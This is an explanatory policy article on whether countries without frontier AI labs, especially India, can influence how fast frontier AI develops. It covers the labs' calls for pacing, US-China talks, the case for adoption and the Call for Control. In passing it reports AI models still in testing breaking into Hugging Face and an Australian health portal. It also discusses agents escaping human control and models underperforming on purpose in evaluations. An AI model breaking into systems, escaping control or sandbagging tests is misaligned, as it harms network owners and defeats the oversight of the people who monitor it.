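# Countries without frontier AI labs: their say over the pace of AI development and their exposure to AI agents

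## Frontier AI labs, AI agents and the talks over pace

Most countries have no company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nearly all such companies are in the United States and China, and the talks about whether they should slow down take place among the companies and between those two governments. The models can also affect countries without such companies. In India, the most populous of these countries, banks, hospitals and power grids run on networked computers that an AI system anywhere in the world can try to break into. Researchers, officials and commentators disagree about whether countries like India can influence how fast the strongest models improve, and whether slower improvement would protect them.

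### Who hosts a frontier lab

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier labs are the companies that train them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and explain a blood test, whereas an older program might only have read X-rays. Frontier labs in the United States include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. The best-known Chinese models include DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi.

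*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, uses training compute to determine which jurisdictions host a frontier developer. Training compute is the number of additions and multiplications that chips perform to train a model, and it serves as a proxy for capability, which is hard to measure. A jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a model with at least 10^26 of these operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. The threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that uses it to define frontier models.

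Schwab and colleagues call a jurisdiction an AI middle power if it hosts no frontier AI developer but has a market, regional influence or a body of rules that gives it some leverage over frontier models. Their sample of twenty includes India, Australia, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Schwab and colleagues write that all twenty must govern models made elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. This is a little too strong, since a government can tax what a foreign company sells on its territory, and the EU's AI Act places duties on foreign developers who sell there. But these governments cannot stop a training run in California. The wider term "non-frontier country" also covers the many smaller countries that have neither a lab nor a middle power's influence.

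Britain, France and Canada are hard to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a literal reading of the test would make Britain a frontier country. Schwab and colleagues nonetheless put Britain in their sample, which makes sense only if DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet, its Californian owner. That is defensible, because Alphabet has the final word on what DeepMind trains and releases. Still, DeepMind's researchers and offices are in Britain, which gives Britain a power over them that India lacks. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but both fell below the line on estimated compute at the end of July.

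Mistral has since brought out a much bigger model, Mistral Large 4. It opened a preview in early October 2026 and released the weights, the files that make up a trained model, later that month. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model beyond its maker's control, whereas customers can reach a closed model only through its maker's own service, which the maker can monitor or switch off. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. Yeniçağ's *Fransız yapay zekâ devi sınırları zorluyor* reported that the training took two months.

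Those two facts are enough for a rough estimate. A chip of this type can perform somewhere between 2.5 and 5 × 10^15 operations a second, depending on the numerical precision, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds. Multiplying it out:

3,800 chips × (2.5 to 5) × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2 to 4 × 10^25 operations

Mistral spent three more weeks on training between the preview and the release. If it used all the chips for that too, the total rises by about a third, to between a quarter and half of 10^26. The 40% is an assumption, but it would have to be badly wrong for the total to reach 10^26.

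So Large 4 probably does not make France a frontier country. The model's ability also suggests this, since the French technology writer Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that it came only fifth among open-weight models on a general intelligence index. It was probably trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's lower threshold for presuming that a model carries systemic risk. With three billion euros of new funding, Mistral may well cross California's threshold before long, but that alone would not put it at the frontier, because the threshold is fixed and the leading labs keep advancing.

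### What an agent does

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands) or other software. Suppose a woman wants to take a train from Delhi to Jaipur on Friday. A chatbot can tell her which trains usually run. An agent, given a one-sentence request, opens the railway's booking site, finds the morning train full, checks the afternoon one against her calendar, fills in her details, pays, and saves the ticket.

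An AI agent runs in a simple loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result comes back to the model as text or an image, and the model proposes the next action. This continues until the model treats the task as finished or someone stops it. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026), defined agents as programs that can carry out tasks without constant human supervision.

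An agent can use the same loop for tasks other than booking trains. One that can find its way through a booking site may also be able to find its way through a hospital's network, trying one password or software flaw after another, and its operator can run hundreds of copies at once.

### Pace and adoption

The pace of AI development is how fast the capabilities of the most advanced models rise. Adoption is how fast people and organisations put AI to use. Either can increase without the other. If every hospital in Maharashtra began writing its discharge letters with a two-year-old model, adoption would jump but the pace of development would stay the same. A lab in San Francisco could also finish a far stronger model and not release it, which would advance the frontier without any adoption outside the lab.

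A government without frontier labs has far more control over how fast its country adopts AI than over how fast AI is developed. The Indian state can speed up or slow down adoption at home because it buys software, supervises banks and runs hospitals. The pace of development depends on what a handful of companies decide to train, on the chips and money they can get, and on what their own governments allow. Much of the disagreement over what India should do comes from this difference. Someone who thinks mainly about jobs, growth and public services will focus on adoption, where Delhi has real power. Someone who thinks mainly about attacks will focus on the pace of development, since a bank that uses no AI can still be attacked by another person's agent. It could even be attacked by an agent that nobody has adopted. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing code and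 models, in July 2026 were still being tested.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align their models (get them to act as people intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm this. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote in a passage that appears in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. On this reading, a slowdown lengthens the interval between one level of capability and the next without setting an upper limit, and Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast".

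### The companies' calls of September 2026

Amodei's words come from his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Anthropic had already spoken in early June of slowing or suspending development, and in late July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the frontier. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

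Amodei gave two main reasons for changing his mind: AI had become able to help improve itself, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a large group of agents could do together. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports his worry that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet. His company sells agents, so the forecast goes somewhat against his commercial interest, though critics have long suspected that such warnings also serve as advertising.

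His plan had three parts, and Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally. In the post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reproduces, he promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems so they could check its safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. He also wanted companies to work out common safety standards, and he supported some form of cooperation between governments.

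The written record consists of one essay and a handful of posts on X within hours of it. The companies held no meeting and signed no joint text. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind and now chief scientist at Alphabet, thought the direction correct and wanted the details worked through. These three and the essay's author all speak for American companies. Nobody named a date, a rate of progress or a penalty, so the only firm commitment is that two companies will have themselves inspected by evaluators they let in.

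The Business Times also questioned whether competition law would permit more coordination. Antitrust authorities may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as a cartel, whatever the motive. A government could presumably remove that obstacle through legislation or an exemption. By then, the US government had gone no further than a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. It had set up the review in early August, and the terms were still unclear.

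Two companies have reported delays, and each decided on its own. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. Pre-training is the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on the American site TechCrunch, Anthropic said its decision had nothing to do with any security incident. These delays are modest, but they are the clearest cases so far of a frontier lab slowing its work.

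### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower purpose. He wanted a protocol that would, above all, keep the strongest models from non-state actors. Expectations for the next round were low. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the two sides would try to settle basic terms such as what a frontier model is, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

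Bessent and China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, held about eight hours of preparatory talks in New York, which covered a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time each government put the result in writing. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announces a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a bilateral channel for SI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents it alongside the text from China's State Council, which is nearly identical but uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI".

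The American dialogue on super intelligence and the Chinese dialogue on AI are the same talks. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, saying that "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese government kept the old one in its own text. People at the labs use "superintelligence" for a future AI that far exceeds human ability, and the American title does not imply any agreement about that kind of AI.

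Neither passage contains a commitment to slow AI development, and Trump publicly spoke against slowing down. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterward, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the American lead was at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, and that he was not looking to open American work up to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control, which a government can support while still developing AI as fast as it can.

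The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have produced, but they have not settled when to use it. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas no shared definition of an AI incident exists. A definition might include the theft of model files or a swarm of agents loose on the internet, or it might be limited to attacks on military networks. Each type of incident would call for a different sort of message.

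Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, sat beside Trump, and Vladimir Putin later joined the two leaders for a three-way meeting. According to the Chinese readout, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, but it gave no details. Washington had not yet published its account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

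The most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who told CNBC in an interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's wording is broader and, in that passage, does not mention the military. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and Bessent stressed that it would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage. In The Straits Times' *The trouble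 with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman dismissed the summit as having agreed nothing of significance. The record supports him, at least on the pace of AI development. The understanding on human control matters for war, but it does not help a country worried about AI agents in its payment system.

### The proposal for agreed limits

The companies returned to the subject in late November. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay asking developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development. A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, under the names of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

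Altman and Brockman's text rests on two principles. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, a level of model ability fixed in advance. In September, Amodei asked for more time between steps. Altman and Brockman instead want a ceiling on ability at any given moment, which a lab could respect while still racing towards it. They want the ceiling even for a perfectly aligned system, arguing that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

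A ceiling requires a ruler. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, in combination with other tests. For a text of N pieces the definition is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to the piece that actually came next. If the model gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, and it would be as uncertain as someone picking blindly among eight options. A lower figure means a better model. The attraction is that labs already compute something like this during training, so the figure is available before a model reaches any customer.

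The measure has considerable drawbacks, and Pachocki concedes some of them. Figures from different labs are hard to compare because they depend on the test text and on how each lab cuts text into pieces. The measure also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published the history of its own models' scores as a contribution to a common measure, but the numbers come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, as InfoCom notes. A perplexity score alone also cannot be used to tell how far a model exceeds people at a task such as breaking into a substation.

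OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor what the model is doing. It cites its September pause as the reason for common standards, because the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other labs were taking similar care. It does not say what score would mark the first threshold, who would enforce it, or what role governments would play. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports a post in which Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

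Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control over its future, and they called on other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This is still one company's proposal and does not bind other labs.

### India's place in the talks

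India had no part in any of these efforts. The September calls came from the heads and founders of American companies, and OpenAI addressed its November proposal to other leading developers, none of them Indian. The Dialogue and the incident channel are bilateral. India does not belong to APEC, whose summit brought Trump to Shenzhen. It could have joined the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched at the United Nations in September, but it did not.

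India's absence from the talks does not reflect general diplomatic weakness. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and a BRICS summit later in the year, and it belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains. Japan, Britain and South Korea, which are rich and have close ties to Washington, were not part of the US-China channel either. Hassabis, who is British but was speaking for Alphabet, was the nearest thing to a voice from outside the two powers.

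## The view that the pace is out of reach and adoption matters more

India's absence from the talks matters less if it could not have changed the pace of AI development and has more to gain from using AI at home. Indian officials and business people stress those gains. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who writes about middle powers, stresses that the United States would not let other countries decide how fast its labs develop AI. Their advice is similar, but they disagree about how much frontier AI matters to a country that does not build it.

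### The ministry's "no reason" to pause

On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's essay, reporters asked India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology whether the country was considering slowing down. "We are not at the frontier end of it", ministry sources replied, so there was "no reason we should pause any of our research". They added that India had never necessarily meant to build frontier models and wanted applications and models that work for its own people, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

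1. The dangers behind the calls for a slowdown come from frontier models.
2. Indian researchers are not building frontier models.
3. So a pause in Indian research would not reduce those dangers.
4. A pause would delay applications that Indians need.
5. Therefore India should not pause its research.

This is a good argument, even though Indian companies are getting more ambitious. Sarvam AI plans a trillion-parameter model, but Mistral Large 4 is already that size and fell short of the frontier.

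The conclusion also concerns only India's own research, which is what the reporters had asked about. The officials did not say that the speed of American labs should not concern India. They spoke anonymously to a news agency, so their words carry less weight than a cabinet decision would.

They also said, "Of course, we are concerned about safety issues". They counted an AI agent that goes beyond its task as a cyber incident, which Indian rules already oblige organisations to report, and said the ministry was tightening the deadline and the required contents of such reports. Four days earlier the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said that AI needs regulation to keep its users safe. He said people can more easily imagine how to make nuclear technology safe than AI, because nuclear technology is physical.

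A reporting rule has limited use against agents. It helps the authorities respond and warn other organisations, but the agent is already inside the network by the time an incident is reported.

In December the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason a consultation paper was late, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Vaishnaw had announced on 8 October that the paper would be out within a month. So by the ministry's own account, work in foreign labs had delayed its public consultation.

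### The argument from adoption

Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian research and policy institute called the Institute for Human Flourishing, goes further than the ministry. He told CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* that for most of India's workforce "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". Diffusion here means adoption. The headline applies his phrase "neither feasible nor desirable" to the debate over an AI slowdown, but Venkatesan was talking about slowing adoption. His argument has these steps:

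1. India imports its most capable AI from foreign companies.
2. Restraint at home would not stop those companies from serving Indian customers.
3. So Indian customers would end up with much the same AI, while Indian firms and workers missed the gains.
4. Small and informal businesses would lose the most.
5. Therefore India should not hold back.

India could restrain the foreign companies too. It banned TikTok in 2020 and could presumably block a chatbot. But a block would do nothing about an attacker in another country, and it would take the tool away from the Indian shopkeeper who uses it to find customers, which is the loss Venkatesan wants to avoid.

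A country that holds back on adopting AI could also lose business to foreign competitors. India's IT and business-process industry earned about 315 billion dollars in the 2026 financial year, and multinational companies employ about 2.36 million people in their own technology and operations centres there. Achyuta Ghosh of the advisory firm HFS Research told CNA that clients already expect faster work at lower cost because of AI. If Indian providers fall behind, clients could move the work to a faster competitor or do it themselves with AI.

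Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, the Indian arm of the Carnegie Endowment, points out that the countries and companies building the strongest models have largely shaped the debate about slowing down. She thinks the more pertinent question for India and much of the Global South is how to use AI in farming, education and public services, where adoption is uneven. Suppose a software company in Bengaluru relies on AI agents while a clinic in rural Bihar still keeps its records on paper. A better model would not help the clinic, which has yet to benefit from existing ones.

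If Singh is right, India also loses little when frontier development slows. It could even gain, because a slowdown would give it time to expand its computing power and strengthen its security, as Kumari suggests in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going amid global calls*. The case for adoption is therefore a reason to oppose a pause in India, but not a pause at the frontier labs in California.

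The cost of catching up also supports this view. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and that India should not wait for one. He would fund basic research across many fields rather than try to match the tens of billions of dollars that others spend on frontier models. Kumari reports that by July the Indian government had allocated a total of 9.3 million hours of chip time under its AI programme. As a rough comparison, Mistral used about 5.5 million hours on a single model, running 3,800 chips for two months.

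Faster adoption also has drawbacks, which the same analysts acknowledge. Ghosh says Indian technology companies are hiring fewer graduates because AI-heavy projects need smaller teams. Jaspreet Bindra, who co-founded the advisory firm AI&Beyond, would slow the use of AI in hiring, credit, welfare, healthcare and workplace surveillance, where an error can permanently harm someone.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

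Leicht makes his main argument in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, which he published in January 2026. He wrote it for AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and campaigners who worry about catastrophic risks from very advanced systems. Many of them, he says, treat middle powers as a lever for moving the labs in the United States and China. He thinks they should stop:

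1. Rules made in a middle power can change how American labs develop AI only while Washington tolerates them.
2. Once a rule becomes burdensome, the labs can enlist the US government, which will not let foreigners govern American AI.
3. So outside rules will fail when they matter most.
4. Attempts to impose them damage the cause of AI safety, both in the United States and in the middle powers.
5. Work on deployment, such as defences against misuse, is neglected and could succeed.
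6. Therefore safety advocates in middle powers should turn from development to deployment.

The hope of steering labs from outside rests largely on the "Brussels effect". A company that must change its product to sell in the European Union often finds it cheaper to make the same change everywhere. Building a separate frontier model for Europe would be impractical, so a condition for entering the European market can govern how a lab trains the model it sells everywhere.

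Leicht thinks the effect works best the first time and when few people are paying attention. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took hold because officials had set up compliance systems before politicians abroad cared much. Presidents and voters now pay attention to AI, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules on American technology companies. He writes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over". In *What AI Summits Are For*, from February, he predicts that the great powers will "fight off any attempts to dictate its pace and shape from the outside".

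He gives several reasons for thinking the attempts do harm. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss the rules as "European-style". Campaigners who announce that they want treaties to constrain the United States make those treaties harder to get. And a government with little bargaining power will distrust advisers who want it to use that power on behalf of the whole world.

His evidence is uneven. He cites the EU AI Act's unpopularity and repeated delays, but he names no case in which a lab used Washington to escape the Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, so that part of his argument is a forecast. He also doubts that the Act adds much transparency beyond what California's Senate Bill 53 requires, though he says he is unsure.

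Events since January support only part of the forecast. Trump's refusal to slow AI development fits Leicht's picture of Washington. The prediction that labs would seek Washington's protection fits less well, since several of their leaders have themselves asked for a slower pace. Labs might resist a foreign rule less if they wanted it, but the rule would still need American consent. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), by Leicht and Singer, Leicht lists what pacing would require: an industry standard, a way to check compliance, and a US government willing to enforce the standard and eventually extend it abroad. In his account, middle powers join only at the end, at Washington's invitation.

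Leicht credits outsiders with a little more power in *Press Play To Continue*, a March essay opposing a pause in AI development. He argues there that a single country outside a treaty could derail it by becoming a haven for computing power. If so, countries without labs could undermine a slowdown, even though they could not bring one about, and they could ask for something in return for their consent. But they would have this leverage only once Washington and Beijing wanted a treaty.

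It is also unclear how well the advice fits India. Oladimeji, commenting on an Effective Altruism forum, objected that Leicht has in mind Canada, the EU and Britain, which have enough economic weight that the people making frontier decisions notice their interests. India has some of that weight because of its market. Its hospitals and power companies have far more catching up to do than Canada's, which if anything strengthens the case for working on deployment.

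### Good-enough models and the best models

Leicht does not share the Indian government's confidence in modest models. He attended the AI Impact Summit in Delhi and writes in *The Delhi Gap* that most people there believed frontier progress would soon level off, and that "good enough" domestic AI beats the best foreign AI for almost every use. He thinks they are badly wrong and that access to frontier models will become a strategic necessity. He grants that the companies saying so have something to sell, but replies that this does not make them mistaken. However, the essay largely takes the point for granted and relies on the trillions of dollars that investors have staked on it, though investors have lost fortunes on new technologies before.

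Which view fits better depends on how the AI is used. A tool that writes discharge letters for a hospital does not get worse when a frontier lab trains a better model, but the hospital's network defences in effect do, because an attacker may be using that model. The ministry's view therefore fits the letters, while Leicht's fits the network and also India's IT exporters, who have to keep up with competitors.

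Leicht's *Cut Off*, published in May, describes another weakness in the adoption plan. Indian firms can adopt only what foreign labs will sell them, and Leicht expects access to the best models to be limited for three reasons. First, labs will hold back models that could help attackers and offer them first to trusted defenders, as Anthropic did in April with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Second, chips are scarce, and each new user of a frontier model takes up some of them. A software company can sell another licence at almost no cost, so it wants every market it can get, but a lab short of chips has less reason to seek customers in India. Third, once the US government has a say over releases, Leicht expects it to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes.

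Falling prices would help less than people hope, because last year's capability becomes cheap while the newest models stay expensive. Kumari reports that by September some AI companies had restricted access to certain models in India. Venkatesan is right that Indian restraint would not stop foreign firms from serving Indian customers, but restraint by the US government or San Francisco's AI companies could.

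Leicht still wants middle powers to adopt AI. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Their focus on frontier AI distinguishes them from the ministry. To secure access, Leicht suggests that American allies offer cheap energy for data centres in exchange for contracts that guarantee them the best models. Without such measures, he expects a grim outcome. In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded in June, he said that most countries would face the risks of AI and miss the benefits.

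### Why the pace still concerns India

A country can be harmed by technology it did not build. Sweden had no part in building the reactor at Chernobyl, but after the explosion in 1986 Swedish herders had to throw away contaminated reindeer meat. People sometimes stretch the ministry's argument into the claim that the pace of frontier AI is not India's concern because India is not building frontier AI. That claim wrongly assumes that a country need only worry about the technology it builds.

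AI can also do harm from a distance. CNA reports that an experimental OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health data portal while still in internal training. As with the Hugging Face break-in, declining to adopt the model would not have protected the portal.

Leicht thinks that setting up international rules in advance will fail, but in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025) he accepts that harm crosses borders and that countries are unlikely to deal with many of the large harms through national measures alone. In his January essay, he writes that harm from misuse may appear first and most dramatically in middle powers, because their governments are slow to prepare and criminals see their rich populations as targets. The point about wealth fits Canada better than India, but a criminal who can run thousands of agents cheaply may not need rich victims.

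Cross-border harm gives India a reason to care about the pace of AI development only if the harm depends on that pace. If attackers can do most of their damage with models that anyone can already download, slowing frontier development would do little to reduce the harm.

India also has an interest in the terms of any slowdown. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* notes that Amodei paired pacing with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Those measures mainly target China, but Leicht expects action against distillation to bring stricter checks on customers generally, and Indian start-ups would have to pass them.

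### Caring about the pace and working on something else

The best reply on behalf of the adoption view is that a country can care a great deal about the pace and still be right to spend its effort elsewhere. Let L be the loss that India expects from attacks by AI agents. A slowdown would cut that loss by a fraction s, and a diplomatic campaign would raise the chance of a slowdown by p. The same money and staff, put into defences, would cut the loss by a fraction d. The campaign is the better use of them only if

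p × s × L > d × L

Suppose the diplomatic campaign would raise the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point, and a slowdown would halve India's loss from AI attacks. The campaign would then prevent an expected 0.5% of the loss. If the same effort spent on securing hospitals and banks would prevent 2%, India should spend it there. This comparison doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so greater alarm about AI attacks does not by itself give India a reason to switch to diplomacy. Leicht would also count the harm from American retaliation, which makes the campaign look even worse.

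The reply is strong for ordinary break-ins, where defences do some good. It is much weaker for the extreme case that worries many people at the labs, in which an AI system escapes human control completely. A hospital firewall wouldn't help much against that, so d is close to zero, and even a very small chance of changing the pace could be worth more than defences. So how far someone accepts the adoption view depends partly on which danger they have in mind.

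Effort is also less interchangeable than the formula assumes. A diplomat who negotiates a United Nations declaration would not otherwise be installing fixes on a hospital's computers in Lucknow. India could do some of both kinds of work, unless Leicht is right that the diplomacy itself brings retaliation.

The reply also works only for a country that builds the defences. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, has called AI a "weapon system" and wants India to speed up its development while building its own defence layer, Kumari reports. Pushing adoption without that layer would connect more clinics, banks and substations to networks that agents can attack.

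The calculation also treats India as acting alone, but Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. A campaign by twenty countries might raise p well above what India could achieve alone, with each country contributing only a fraction of what India would have to contribute by itself.

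## The view that countries without labs can set limits together

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Supporters of joint limits accept that no country outside the United States and China can govern the labs alone. They hope many countries together can write common rules, build an institution to check compliance, and make it uncomfortable for the two powers to stay outside.

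### The Call for Control

The statement fits on a page. In the text that President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full, the leaders make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks.
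2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

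Leaders or ministers from twenty countries signed at the launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Some reports gave 21 or 22 countries, probably because they counted names and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Nobody from South Asia or Latin America signed. A day later, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had still not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

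The statement is not binding. It creates no agency and names no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, so governments would have to negotiate these later. The first demand is also odd, because the leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing, which only a government can impose.

The leaders also did not ask outright for slower development, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes. A compulsory test before deployment could delay a release, but the lab could keep training its next model in the meantime. A model can also do harm before anyone deploys it, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

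In an open letter on 13 October, some 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body that would set standards for containing models and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Labs would at first have to cut frontier models off from all outside networks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential danger. If he is right, containment standards still look like a good remedy, because they would require better engineering.

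### India's missing signature

There is no public sign that India has joined since September, and the government has not explained why it stayed out. Its leaders' stated views don't explain the decision. At the G7 summit in June, Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for common standards and testing frameworks for AI and said that global rules in civil aviation and shipping had benefited every country, according to Business Standard's *At G7 Summit, PM Modi says access to AI must be broad*. His request is close to the second demand in the Call.

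India may have declined to sign the Call because it offers little of what India has been asking for, access to the models themselves. This is more plausible than loyalty to the BRICS group, since South Africa and the Emirates belong to it too and both signed. India may also have wanted to avoid annoying Washington, but other American partners signed without obvious damage to their relations. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists India, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the nine partners that joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration in November. The last three had all signed the Call two months earlier.

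### How the proposed institution would work

The leaders describe their institution in a single sentence, so most of the detail is still open. Suppose the members choose this threshold: a model can break into a typical hospital's network and take control of it without human help. The institution might then work like this:

1. **Standards.** Experts from the member countries design the test. They build a copy of a hospital network, set a time limit and decide what counts as taking control.
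2. **Verification.** A lab runs the test at agreed points while it trains a model, and reports the results. Inspectors repeat the test. They also check that the lab has no stronger model it did not declare, and that the model is not doing badly on purpose.
3. **Convening.** When a model passes, the institution calls governments together within days. They discuss whether the lab should add safeguards, delay the release or stop training.

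Countries without labs can write the standards without anyone's permission. Twenty of them could publish the hospital test next year, and labs might adopt it voluntarily if it were good.

Verification is much harder. An evaluator in Nairobi can test any model on sale there, but she needs the lab's cooperation to examine one still in training, and the lab's government can forbid it. This has already happened to Britain, a close American ally. CNA reports that in October the Trump administration lifted a block on American labs giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. Britain had the experts, and at least some of the labs would presumably have given them access, but the testing still depended on the American government's permission.

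Convening a meeting is easy, but the institution would first have to know that a model had crossed the threshold, which again requires verification. Only the lab or its government can halt the training. The Call does not say what the states would do once they met. Those without labs could close their markets to the model, which might persuade a company to add safeguards. A binding order from the UN Security Council would be stronger, but the United States and China can each veto one.

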